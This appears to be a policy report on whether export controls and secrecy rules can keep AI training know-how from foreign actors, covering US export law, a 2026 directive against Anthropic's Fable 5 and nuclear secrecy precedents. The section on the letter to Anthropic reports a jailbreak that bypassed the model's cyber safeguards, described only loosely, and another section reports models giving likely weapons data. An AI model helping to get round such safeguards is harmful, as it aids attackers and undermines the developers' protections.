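# Can export controls and secrecy rules stop AI training know-how reaching foreign actors through private firms?

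## What AI training know-how is and what it would mean to stop it

AI training know-how is the practical knowledge a company needs to turn computing power and raw data into a working AI model. Some of it is recorded in files and documents, and some is known only to people who have done the work. Private companies hold most of it. Foreign firms and governments want it because the same knowledge can serve a search engine or an intelligence agency. Governments have long had two ways to keep technical knowledge in the country. They can classify it, which means declaring it secret, or put it under export control, which means requiring a licence before it goes to a foreign place or person. Both were developed around weapons and machinery. Whether either can stop a method for training a language model from reaching foreign actors depends on what the knowledge consists of and how it spreads.

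### From raw text to a running service

A large language model produces text by calculating with billions of numbers called weights, and training sets their values. The leading companies publish little about how they do this, so the fullest descriptions come from developers who chose to be open. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the development of a model with 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is a candid account by Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, of how it trained SmolLM3, which has three billion weights. The leading commercial models are much larger, and their makers presumably know things that neither document contains.

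Work starts with data selection. A developer gathers text from the web, books and code archives, removes duplicates and junk, and decides how much of each kind the model should read. Ettinger and colleagues cleaned about 9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and drew a mix of roughly 6 trillion from them. The right proportions are hard to guess. Hugging Face began its tests with 25 per cent computer code, as earlier research advised, but cut the share to 10 per cent after scores on English tests fell. The know-how consists of the dataset (24 terabytes for SmolLM3), the cleaning code and the mix. The mix is the easiest to carry off because it is a list of percentages short enough to memorise. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on another model, describes an in-house crawler that harvested trillions of tokens. A reader learns from the report what to build but would still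 have to build it.

The pre-training recipe sets out how to run the long first phase, in which the model learns to predict the next token. It specifies the model's internal design, its size, the settings of the learning algorithm and the order in which different data arrive. All of this fits in a configuration file and a few pages of explanation, so it is easy to pass on. Developers also borrow from one another openly. Hugging Face notes that the Chinese model Kimi K2 started from the design of another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3. A configuration file leaves out the ideas that failed. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites practitioners who find that many ideas do well in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of their 32-billion-weight model at about 56 days on 1,024 chips, or about $2.75 million. That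 figure covers applying their best recipe and includes almost none of the cost of finding it. A rival who gets hold of a recipe still has to pay for the training run but can skip much of the search.

Running thousands of chips together is the part of AI training that written knowledge covers least well. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Chinese owner of TikTok that identified 38,236 explicit failures in three months, plus 5,948 in which a job hung or slowed down without a clear error message. In one case, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines that were producing wrong results without reporting an error. They also stopped jobs by hand 9,582 times, mainly to change the code. Hugging Face had trained SmolLM3 on about 1 trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens when the team discovered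 that chips sharing the model had all used the same random seed, which spoiled the starting weights. The team had to start again. The fix took a few lines of code, but the team noticed the problem only because it had trained a similar model before and could see that the new one was lagging. Cluster software can be copied as a file, but the skill of diagnosing such faults is largely tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot fully write down, so it spreads when those people move.

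After pre-training, a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it practises on simulated tasks and a scoring rule rewards success. A task together with its scoring rule is called an environment. Environments are code, so they are as easy to copy as any other code, and much of the software for this kind of training is already public. The reinforcement learning in *Motif 3* (2026) was built on two open-source libraries from the chipmaker NVIDIA, one for the training procedure and one for the environments and their scoring. A leading company keeps private its own environments and its judgement about which ones improve a model. Making these choices well takes many repeated runs. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, ran each stage after pre-training several times with different settings.

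Evaluation is needed throughout the process, because without tests nobody can tell whether a change helped. Small trial models often score no better than chance on hard questions, so Ettinger and colleagues had to devise substitute measures that detect progress earlier. Test suites are files that can be transferred at once, but knowing when to distrust a score takes longer to pass on. In the SmolLM3 case, the usual training curve looked fine, and only the comparison with an older model revealed the fault.

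Serving, the last step, means running the finished model for users at an acceptable speed and price. This knowledge is mostly code and settings fitted to particular chips, so it moves easily between companies with similar hardware and is less useful elsewhere. Some of it affects how the model is designed. For example, Step 3.5 Flash uses only 11 billion of its weights for each token, which keeps the cost of running it low. Serving also exposes the model's outputs to outsiders, who may use them for their own purposes.

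Few people can do all this. Scher's working estimate is that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to the most advanced models, and Hugging Face reckons that two or three people with enough chips could now pre-train a model like Meta's Llama 3. If that is right, a company can lose much of its practical skill if a handful of people resign.

### The finished model and the means of making the next one

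Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model at the level of ability it had when the weights were copied. Someone who knows the training methods can make successive new models.

The distinction between know-how and products is older than AI. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), from a panel advising the Pentagon, urged the government to concentrate on controlling design and manufacturing know-how and to free most products from control. The panel reasoned that a country cannot take back know-how it has released and that the recipient builds further advances on it, while someone who buys a product mostly gets the use of it.

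Weights fit that scheme imperfectly. Their owner can copy them without limit, retrain them for a new purpose and use their outputs to train something else, none of which a buyer can do with a jet engine. But much about a model can't be learned from its weights. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the pre-training data of the leading open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) is not disclosed, so researchers who build on them cannot be sure whether a gain comes from a new method or from data the model was already trained on. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suspect that protecting training methods gets less attention than protecting weights, although a stolen method could let someone train a powerful model with fewer resources. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI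 development, and they want to keep dangerous abilities from spreading at all.

Weights and methods are both dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military uses. A model that repairs faults in its owner's software can also look for faults in an enemy's. Methods are even more general. A reinforcement learning procedure works the same way whether it rewards a model for passing a software test or for breaking into a computer system, and cluster software runs the same way for a chatbot as for a targeting system. Regulators therefore cannot restrict the military uses of a training method by singling out one part of it.

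### Who decides, and who is bound

Under classification, a government official decides that information is secret, and only approved people may hold it. The rules bind those people, chiefly officials, soldiers and cleared contractors. The Defense Science Board ranked classification as the most effective control because the knowledge stays within a small group whose members the government can identify. A company that develops a training method with its own money and staff is ordinarily not bound by these rules, and may use, sell or publish what it knows. American law has exceptions. For example, certain nuclear information is secret from its creation, whoever produced it, and the government can impose secrecy orders on inventions. Barnett and Scher list both as precedents to study for AI.

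Export controls apply directly to private companies, whether or not they have ever worked for the state. Officials list restricted goods and knowledge, and anyone holding them needs a licence before sending them abroad or, in some cases, sharing them with a foreigner at home. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for dual-use goods and knowledge. The holder may still use the knowledge, improve it and sell it to Americans, and may often publish it, subject to legal tests that matter a great deal for AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied these powers to finished models in a letter to the AI company Anthropic. China is moving in the same direction. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that a draft list of restricted technologies includes AI, and remarks that the meaning of "export"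 is less clear for a model than for a metal ingot.

### Six routes abroad

Know-how can reach a foreign actor by six routes, and they differ in how much they carry.

1. Sale or service. OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to press reporting in the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, and export law allowed it.
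2. Movement of staff. An engineer who has spent three years keeping a large cluster alive takes a job with a foreign developer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the point that confidentiality agreements may cover specific information but leave general expertise free to go.
3. Publication. Alibaba's team began its first Qwen models from the published design of Meta's Llama.
4. Theft. An employee copies a company's training code to a private account and passes it to a competitor abroad.
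5. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted unauthorised efforts by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot, as reported by Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Moonshot denies that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.
6. Independent rediscovery. A foreign laboratory runs its own experiments and arrives at the same method with no help from anyone.

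In 1976 the Defense Science Board ranked 17 such channels, with turnkey factories and licences that include extensive teaching at the top and trade exhibits at the bottom, though it admitted that the ranking was a matter of judgement. It found that know-how generally moves best when the giver actively teaches the receiver over a long period. That still sounds right for cluster engineering but less so for publication, because the Olmo 3 release includes the data, the code, intermediate versions of the model and the training logs, which is far more than a sales brochure offered in the 1970s. The Board also thought that taking a product apart rarely reveals how to make it. Distillation weakens that assumption, since a rival can learn from a model's answers without seeing its weights.

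### Prevent, delay, or raise the cost

Stopping a transfer can mean preventing it, delaying it or raising its cost. Prevention means that the recipient never gets the knowledge, while delay means only that it arrives later. Raising the cost means making the recipient spend more, for instance on hiring, middlemen or chips for repeated experiments, even if the knowledge arrives no later. Delay and cost overlap, because a rich recipient can often spend more to shorten a delay.

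A delay means little without a comparison. Suppose a company would pass on a method at date *T*, the recipient would work it out alone at date *R*, and some other route would deliver it at date *O*. If *T* is the earliest of the three, a perfect control on the company gains

delay = min(*R*, *O*) − *T*.

Suppose the company would sell the method in January, a paper describing it would appear in April, and the recipient's own engineers would work it out in June. The control then delays the recipient by three months, however many years it stays in force. If the paper would have come out before January, the control causes no delay. It prevents the recipient from ever getting the method only if neither *R* nor *O* ever arrives.

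The Defense Science Board reasoned similarly. It wanted officials to judge American lead time against both the receiving country's current practice and how fast that country was advancing. Where both countries were making small, steady improvements, it expected the gap to narrow with or without controls. It reserved outright refusal for breakthroughs that the other side had not made.

An AI developer's access to computing power affects how soon it would find a method on its own. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half of them needed less computing power than eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips provide. A modest laboratory could repeat that work, so *R* may be close for such ideas. But some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only at large scale, and a developer short of chips may take much longer to confirm them. So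 the value of keeping a method secret depends partly on how well a government controls hardware.

### What counts as evidence

Legal texts show what companies need permission to do, but not whether they comply. Some legal requirements are also not public. For example, the Commerce Department sent its order to Anthropic as a letter and never published it in the government's official journal, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

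Company cases give the most detail about how know-how leaves companies, but they over-represent clumsy transfers, because a transfer ends up in court records only if someone notices it and objects. Lawful transfers don't appear in those records. When a company announces that a rival has distilled its model, outsiders can seldom check the claim.

Academic studies compare many firms or countries, mostly in other industries, and often measure something related to the question rather than the question itself. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls hindered innovation at the affected firms. This finding is relevant to whether controls hold a rival back, but it does not establish whether any particular know-how got past them.

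Evidence from observing the AI industry is current and specific, but it depends on what companies choose to disclose. Hugging Face concedes that published reports "only show what worked", and the companies with the most valuable secrets disclose the least.

Measurements of lag compare the abilities of models from different countries. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, and in July judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American one released about six months earlier. According to the National Law Review, the size of the gap depends on who measures it. The larger weakness of these measurements is that lag reflects chips, money and release dates as well as know-how. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, but Lin reports that a person who knows its operations said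 the interval could exceed a year without any overseas computing power. Moonshot's lag could then grow even if nobody had kept any training methods secret.

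## What US export control law covers, and its first use on AI models

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US rules on dual-use exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover knowledge as well as goods, but most of their licence requirements apply to items on a list, and BIS has never listed methods for training general-purpose AI models. In January 2025 it listed the weights of the largest models, then declined to enforce the entry. The government first used export control law against an AI model in June 2026, when it sent a letter to one company instead of using the list.

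### A conversation in California

Suppose an engineer at an AI company in California explains an unpublished reinforcement learning recipe at a whiteboard to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. The recipe covers which environments to use, in what order, how to score them, and which settings ruined earlier runs. Does the engineer need an export licence to share it?

She first has to ask whether the recipe is "technology". The EAR define technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, which can be software or hardware. The information can take any form, including a file, a drawing or a spoken explanation. The recipe is probably technology, because anyone who wants to develop this model the same way needs it.

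That alone does not trigger a licence. The EAR include a long list of controlled items, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The entries for technology mostly cover only information "required" for a listed item, which the EAR define as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the item's controlled performance. A process for making an advanced chip can meet that standard. The list has no entry for language models, so there is no listed item for which the recipe would be "required". The nearest candidate is an entry on technology for developing "intrusion software", roughly hacking tools. If the recipe trained a model to write such tools, BIS could try to invoke that entry, but the link is indirect because the recipe produces a model, which may then produce a tool. The same recipe might also serve equally well for repairing bugs. Technology that is not on any list falls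 into a residual category called EAR99, which most people in most countries may receive without a licence.

If BIS had listed the recipe, the engineer would next have to ask whether she had released it, meaning revealed it to a foreign person. Under the EAR, a conversation or an inspection that reveals the technology can be a release, so the whiteboard session would count. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access. Giving the colleague an account on the server that stores the recipe would therefore not be a release until he opened the file. The rule is hard to apply to tacit knowledge, because it passes over months in remarks about a failing run or a suspicious score, and few people would think to log each remark as a possible export.

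The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) treat a release of technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If an engineer in California shared a training recipe with a Chinese colleague there, it would be an export to China, and if the colleague were Canadian, it would be an export to Canada. If the colleague held a green card, there would be no export, because the EAR do not count permanent residents as foreign persons. The rule makes sense for knowledge because customs officers cannot inspect what an engineer remembers when he flies home.

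Other industries have dealt with deemed exports for decades. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes the usual method, a Technology Control Plan, under which an employer screens staff, logs access to sensitive systems and audits itself. It also notes that foreign nationals make up a substantial part of the American AI workforce in key technical fields. A licence requirement for training methods would therefore first affect colleagues who already work together.

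The EAR do not apply to information that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it further, for example on an open website. They also exclude information that arises from fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy for commercial or security reasons. A company's secret recipe meets neither condition, but the company can usually publish it without permission, because the EAR restrict the publication of unclassified technology only in a few cases, such as some encryption software. The company can therefore be free to publish a recipe even when it would need a licence to share it privately with a colleague. Once the recipe is public, discussing it no longer requires a licence. The exclusion exists partly because of free-speech principles and partly because controlling what everyone can read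 is futile.

The engineer needs no licence under current law because BIS has not listed her recipe, even though the recipe is probably technology, she has certainly released it, and no exclusion protects her.

### Bad ends, American help and the military rules

Part 744 of the EAR adds requirements that depend on who will receive something and how they will use it, and these can apply to unlisted technology. An exporter may need a licence to deal with a company on BIS's blacklist, the Entity List, or to supply something they know will help a foreign military's intelligence service. BIS can also send a particular company an "is-informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for a specified export. This power isn't limited to listed goods, so BIS could in principle write to the engineer's employer and name the recipe, but only if it had learned that the recipe existed.

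Section 744.6 bars US persons, wherever they are, from knowingly supporting certain activities without a licence. These are the development of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, in the circumstances the section describes, and certain foreign military-intelligence work. Support includes performing a contract, a service or a job, even when no American goods or technology change hands. In October 2022 BIS extended the section to work on the most advanced chips in China, but it has written no equivalent for training AI models. An American who joins a Chinese laboratory and helps it build a chatbot breaks this rule only if she knows, or has strong reason to believe, that the work may serve one of the prohibited purposes.

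BIS came closer to covering AI training in a May 2025 policy statement. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned that supplying advanced chips or services to data centres that train models for Chinese companies raises a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use, and that a foreign company doing such training could be added to the Entity List. A red flag obliges an exporter to ask more questions, which is much weaker than a ban on teaching a Chinese company how to train a model.

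The State Department regulates military technology separately, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). ITAR controls technical data, which is information for designing, making or operating the weapons and equipment on the US Munitions List. It also controls defence services, which include helping or training a foreign person to design, build, repair or use such equipment, whether in the United States or abroad. An engineer who adapts a model to guide a foreign government's missile is performing a defence service, arguably even if every technique she uses comes from a textbook. ITAR does not apply if she explains the same techniques for use in a chatbot.

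ITAR's exclusion for public information is narrower than the EAR's, which matters for what models produce. To qualify, information has to come out through named channels such as bookshops, libraries or university research. Just Security reports that the Law Reform Institute put plain questions to models from four leading American developers, without trying to defeat their safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one weapons category, though nobody built the items to check the answers. The test suggests that a developer could export military information by accident, while the methods it used to train the model remain outside ITAR.

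### The entry for model weights

ECCN 4E091 was the only attempt to put AI models on the list. It was part of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025, mostly to ration advanced chips among countries. The rule's abstract in the Federal Register describes a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The law firm Faegre Drinker gives the threshold as more than 10²⁶ computational operations in training, where an operation is a single arithmetical step, such as multiplying two numbers.

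Open-weight models of any size were exempt, consistent with the exclusion for published information. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the entry also did not cover a closed model trained with less computing power than the most advanced published one. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer have been covered. The drafters evidently saw little point in licensing a model when anyone could download one trained with more computing power.

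If a company built a closed model on top of an open one, the entry counted only the extra training. It applied if that training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. The second limit was higher than the first only once an open model had passed the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If the leading open model had used 3 × 10²⁶, for example, a company could have added up to 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations and sent the result abroad without a licence under this entry.

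The rule also extended American jurisdiction to weights that a foreign data centre produced with controlled American chips, according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). Retraining or compressing a model did not exempt it from the controls. Companies headquartered in certain allied countries could hold listed weights without individual licences if they met security standards and kept the files out of China and other arms-embargoed countries. Cloud providers were warned to ask customers from outside those allied countries whether they planned to send the weights abroad before helping them train a listed model.

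All these provisions concern model weights, the numbers that training produces. The threshold measured how much computation a developer had used, and did not measure the data mixture, the environments or the software that kept the chips running. If a company needed a licence to send its finished model to a Chinese firm, ECCN 4E091 would not have stopped it from emailing the firm the training recipe instead.

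ECCN 4E091 was in the regulations for 22 months but bound no one in practice, so its effect was never tested, even for weights. BIS (2025) gave exporters 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that the requirements would have "stifled American innovation", as ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported. The text stayed in the regulations until a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records, although many accounts date the rescission to BIS's announcement.

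### Chips for rent

The November 2026 rule controls the chips that Chinese companies rent, but it does not replace the earlier control on models. Under a new section 744.24 of the EAR, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. The Olmo 3 team used 1,024 such chips for its main training run, so the threshold is below the scale of even a modest open research project.

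BIS counts linked sites together, so splitting the work among them does not avoid the requirement. The requirement can also arise after delivery. For example, a data centre in Malaysia that already owns the chips needs permission if it later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that serve only shopping or content recommendation systems are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement. BIS also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned recipients.

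According to Holland & Knight, BIS explained that the rule's licence requirement can apply when a data centre rents chips to an intermediary that trains models for a Chinese company. But the chips trigger the requirement, so section 744.24 does not cover a consultant who supplies no computing power and only tells the Chinese company how to train its model. The rule may slow independent rediscovery of a training method, but it does not restrict anyone from passing one on.

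### The letter to Anthropic

In early June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards to block cybersecurity tasks that could help an attacker. On 12 June the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' reprint of a Bloomberg report, reports that Anthropic had to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick expressly included deemed exports and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

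Lutnick's letter was an is-informed letter, a tool that BIS had used fairly often. Such letters had typically told chip companies that they needed licences to supply particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). But Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

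Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models that night for everyone, including Americans. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass the model's safeguards. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

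The administration described a much more serious problem. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both versions in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, but neither side published enough for an outsider to choose between them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

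Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Three days later, two House members from each party sent Lutnick questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. They asked what evidence supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk, whether other developers' models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that Congress set for emerging technologies. Commerce had not consulted other agencies in that way. Kessler told the committee in July that is-informed letters do not need the formal sign-off that licence applications receive from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as S&P Global (2026) reported. His answer addresses the procedure for issuing the letter, but it does not fully answer the members' question about the emerging-technology statute, which Lutnick had also cited.

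The government lifted the licence requirement in two stages. In a second letter, dated 26 June, Lutnick lifted it for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the letter and notes that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version the public had used, remained unavailable. On 30 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on 1 July that global access to Fable 5 had returned. According to the 30 June letter, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work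 with officials on protocols for these and future releases, and report malicious activity.

One customer, the San Jose legal software company Legion LegalTech, had meanwhile sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, and NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion asked the court to set the directive aside, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped the case after Lutnick withdrew the controls. No court ruled on whether the directive was lawful.

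### Does answering a prompt export anything?

The directive assumed that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet is an export of the model. BIS had long taken a different view of cloud computing, issuing advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that the industry came to rely on. These treated remote use of software as outside the EAR so long as the provider handed over no controlled software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that a provider of rented computing power is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls.

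Congress has considered changing this. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill had not become law by 18 November. A bill that only one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what existing law means, since legislators sometimes act just to remove doubt. BIS's lobbying for the bill is a bigger problem for Commerce, because it suggests that BIS thought it needed the extra power.

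Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, nonetheless finds the government's authority plausible, at least on its face. He distinguishes three things the government might be controlling. Model weights fit the idea of technology best, but a control on weights would affect foreign employees who work with them directly and mostly leave ordinary users unaffected, since they never receive the weights. Particular answers might also be technology, if they contain information needed to develop or use controlled items such as equipment for cyberattacks. A ban on all foreign use goes further than either, and he thinks Commerce could defend it only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers.

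The Harvard Law Review essay largely agrees about employees, accepting that access to the weights themselves is probably a release. It objects to extending this to users, who never see the weights, the architecture or the source code, since BIS has said that potential access is not a release. Commerce might reply that a rival can use a model's answers to train its own (distillation), so access eventually gives the technology away. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which machines run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously recover the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every prompt one.

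The analogy is persuasive for users but could undermine the essay's position on employees. Weights are also numbers that a machine runs and that nobody can read as instructions. A court that likened them to object code might conclude that even an employee's direct use of them is not a deemed export. The outcome would then depend as much on how the judge classified the weights as on how she understood access.

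The theory about answers avoids this difficulty because the user does receive the answer. According to Just Security, it is clear that existing law can cover an AI system's output and that the company running the model would normally be the exporter. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that Lutnick did not identify any controlled item that the answers might help someone develop. He restricted the models themselves, before anyone had asked them a question. A narrower directive, aimed at assistance with named kinds of hacking tool, would have had a stronger legal basis.

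The legal authorities Lutnick cited are a poor match for the scope of his order. Section 744.22 of the EAR covers military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but he applied it to everyone, including Canadians. He also relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. In an analysis on Mondaq (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

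Anthropic might have had a defence in the exclusion for published software. The Harvard Law Review essay presents this defence as plausible because so many people could use Fable 5. It seems one of the weaker arguments, since the public could use the service but not download the model. The essay also discusses whether the president's emergency sanctions powers would have worked better. The Treasury already uses them to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers.

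The government's case looks strongest for foreign staff who handled weights and weakest for ordinary foreign customers, who were presumably far more numerous. Because Legion withdrew, this is only a reading of the regulations. In its November rule, BIS again claimed power over remote use, this time of chips. The rule treats a change in what a data centre does with its hardware as a new transfer that needs a licence. WilmerHale doubts that the statute clearly supports every part of that rule either.

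### Fast, blunt and aimed at a service

The government can use this power very quickly. Anthropic received the letter late in the afternoon and shut both models down that night, before any public debate or court hearing. ECCN 4E091, by contrast, went through formal rulemaking and a four-month grace period and never took effect in practice. The letter's influence also extended beyond the two models it covered. Kessler told the House committee that AI companies now know that BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not cooperate. In the same month, OpenAI held back the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, without Commerce having to impose a licence requirement.

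The order was fast but imprecise. Lutnick wanted to keep two models from foreigners, but for two weeks nobody outside Anthropic could use them, including Americans. The order also locked out foreign researchers inside the company, and Rozenshtein warned that some of them might have been the people best able to repair the fault. Officials first restored access to Mythos 5 alone, for a list of approved organisations, and four days later dropped the control entirely. The order was imprecise partly because of a practical problem that Anthropic might solve with better identity checks, and partly because it restricted whole models when the reported danger lay in one kind of use.

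Little of this carries over to know-how. The government was worried about what users could do with Fable 5, and as far as anyone has reported, Lutnick's letters did not mention how Anthropic had trained it. A foreign engineer who lost access to Mythos 5 on 12 June still remembered the training runs he had worked on, and nothing in the directive's published wording clearly stopped his colleagues from discussing the next one with him. Anyone could also check compliance by trying to log in. If BIS had restricted a reinforcement learning recipe instead, Anthropic could not have complied by switching off a service. It would have had to keep the recipe from foreign engineers who used it every day, perhaps including the one who devised it.

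## Secrecy orders, classification and the limits set by free speech

Export controls restrict who may receive knowledge, but they usually leave its owner free to publish it. Secrecy law can also stop publication, so in principle it is the stronger tool. American officials can legally impose secrecy on a private company's knowledge in three ways. They can bind the company by agreement, treat the information as secret because of its subject, or order that a patent application be kept secret. None of these covers an AI training method that a company develops with its own money and never tries to patent, unless the method reveals something about nuclear weapons or nuclear material.

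### What a contractor agrees to

Presidents set the rules for the ordinary classification system by executive order. Officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage its release would do. They may classify information only if it is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the government, according to the rule quoted in *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), from the Federation of American Scientists' bulletin Secrecy News.

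A private company comes under this system by choosing to do classified work. It signs a security agreement, the government examines its owners and premises, and employees who need access obtain clearances and sign nondisclosure agreements that still bind them after they leave the job. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up his earnings from a book he had published without the agency's review, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed nothing classified.

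If the Army pays an AI company to adapt a model to read satellite images, officials can classify the methods the company devises under the contract. They can't classify the general recipe the company had already used to train the model, unless the company gives the government control of that too. An engineer who knows both has to keep track of what is classified, and that is hard when much of her knowledge is tacit.

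### Secret because of its subject

Nuclear information falls under different rules. FAS's *Security Classification of Information* recounts that when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, it kept the strict controls of the wartime Manhattan Project and named the protected information Restricted Data. This covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of enriched uranium and plutonium, and the use of those materials to generate energy, except what officials have declassified. Lawyers call such information "born secret". According to Secrecy News, the government could hypothetically claim a napkin on which a private citizen had sketched a bomb design.

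Officials have seldom used this power on new private inventions. After public interest groups objected to the power itself, the Energy Department adopted a rule in 1998 that only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may classify privately generated information, and must do so in writing and with public notice. The first notice under the rule appeared in June 2001 and concerned a company in Sydney.

### A laser process and its long wait

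About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235. Reactor fuel needs about 5 per cent, and a bomb needs far more. Michael Goldsworthy and Horst Struve, two scientists at Silex Systems, invented a way to enrich uranium with lasers, which excite only the molecules containing uranium-235 so that a plant can separate them. USEC, an American enrichment company, bought the rights to develop the process in 1996. In 2001 the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* declared parts of the process Restricted Data.

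The owners did not contest the decision, and they had a commercial reason to cooperate, since Silex could not have built an enrichment plant in the United States without a federal licence. According to the company, the American and Australian governments signed a cooperation agreement in May 2000 so that the technology could be used in the United States, and both governments classified it in June 2001. The American government could hardly have imposed secrecy on a Sydney laboratory without Australian help.

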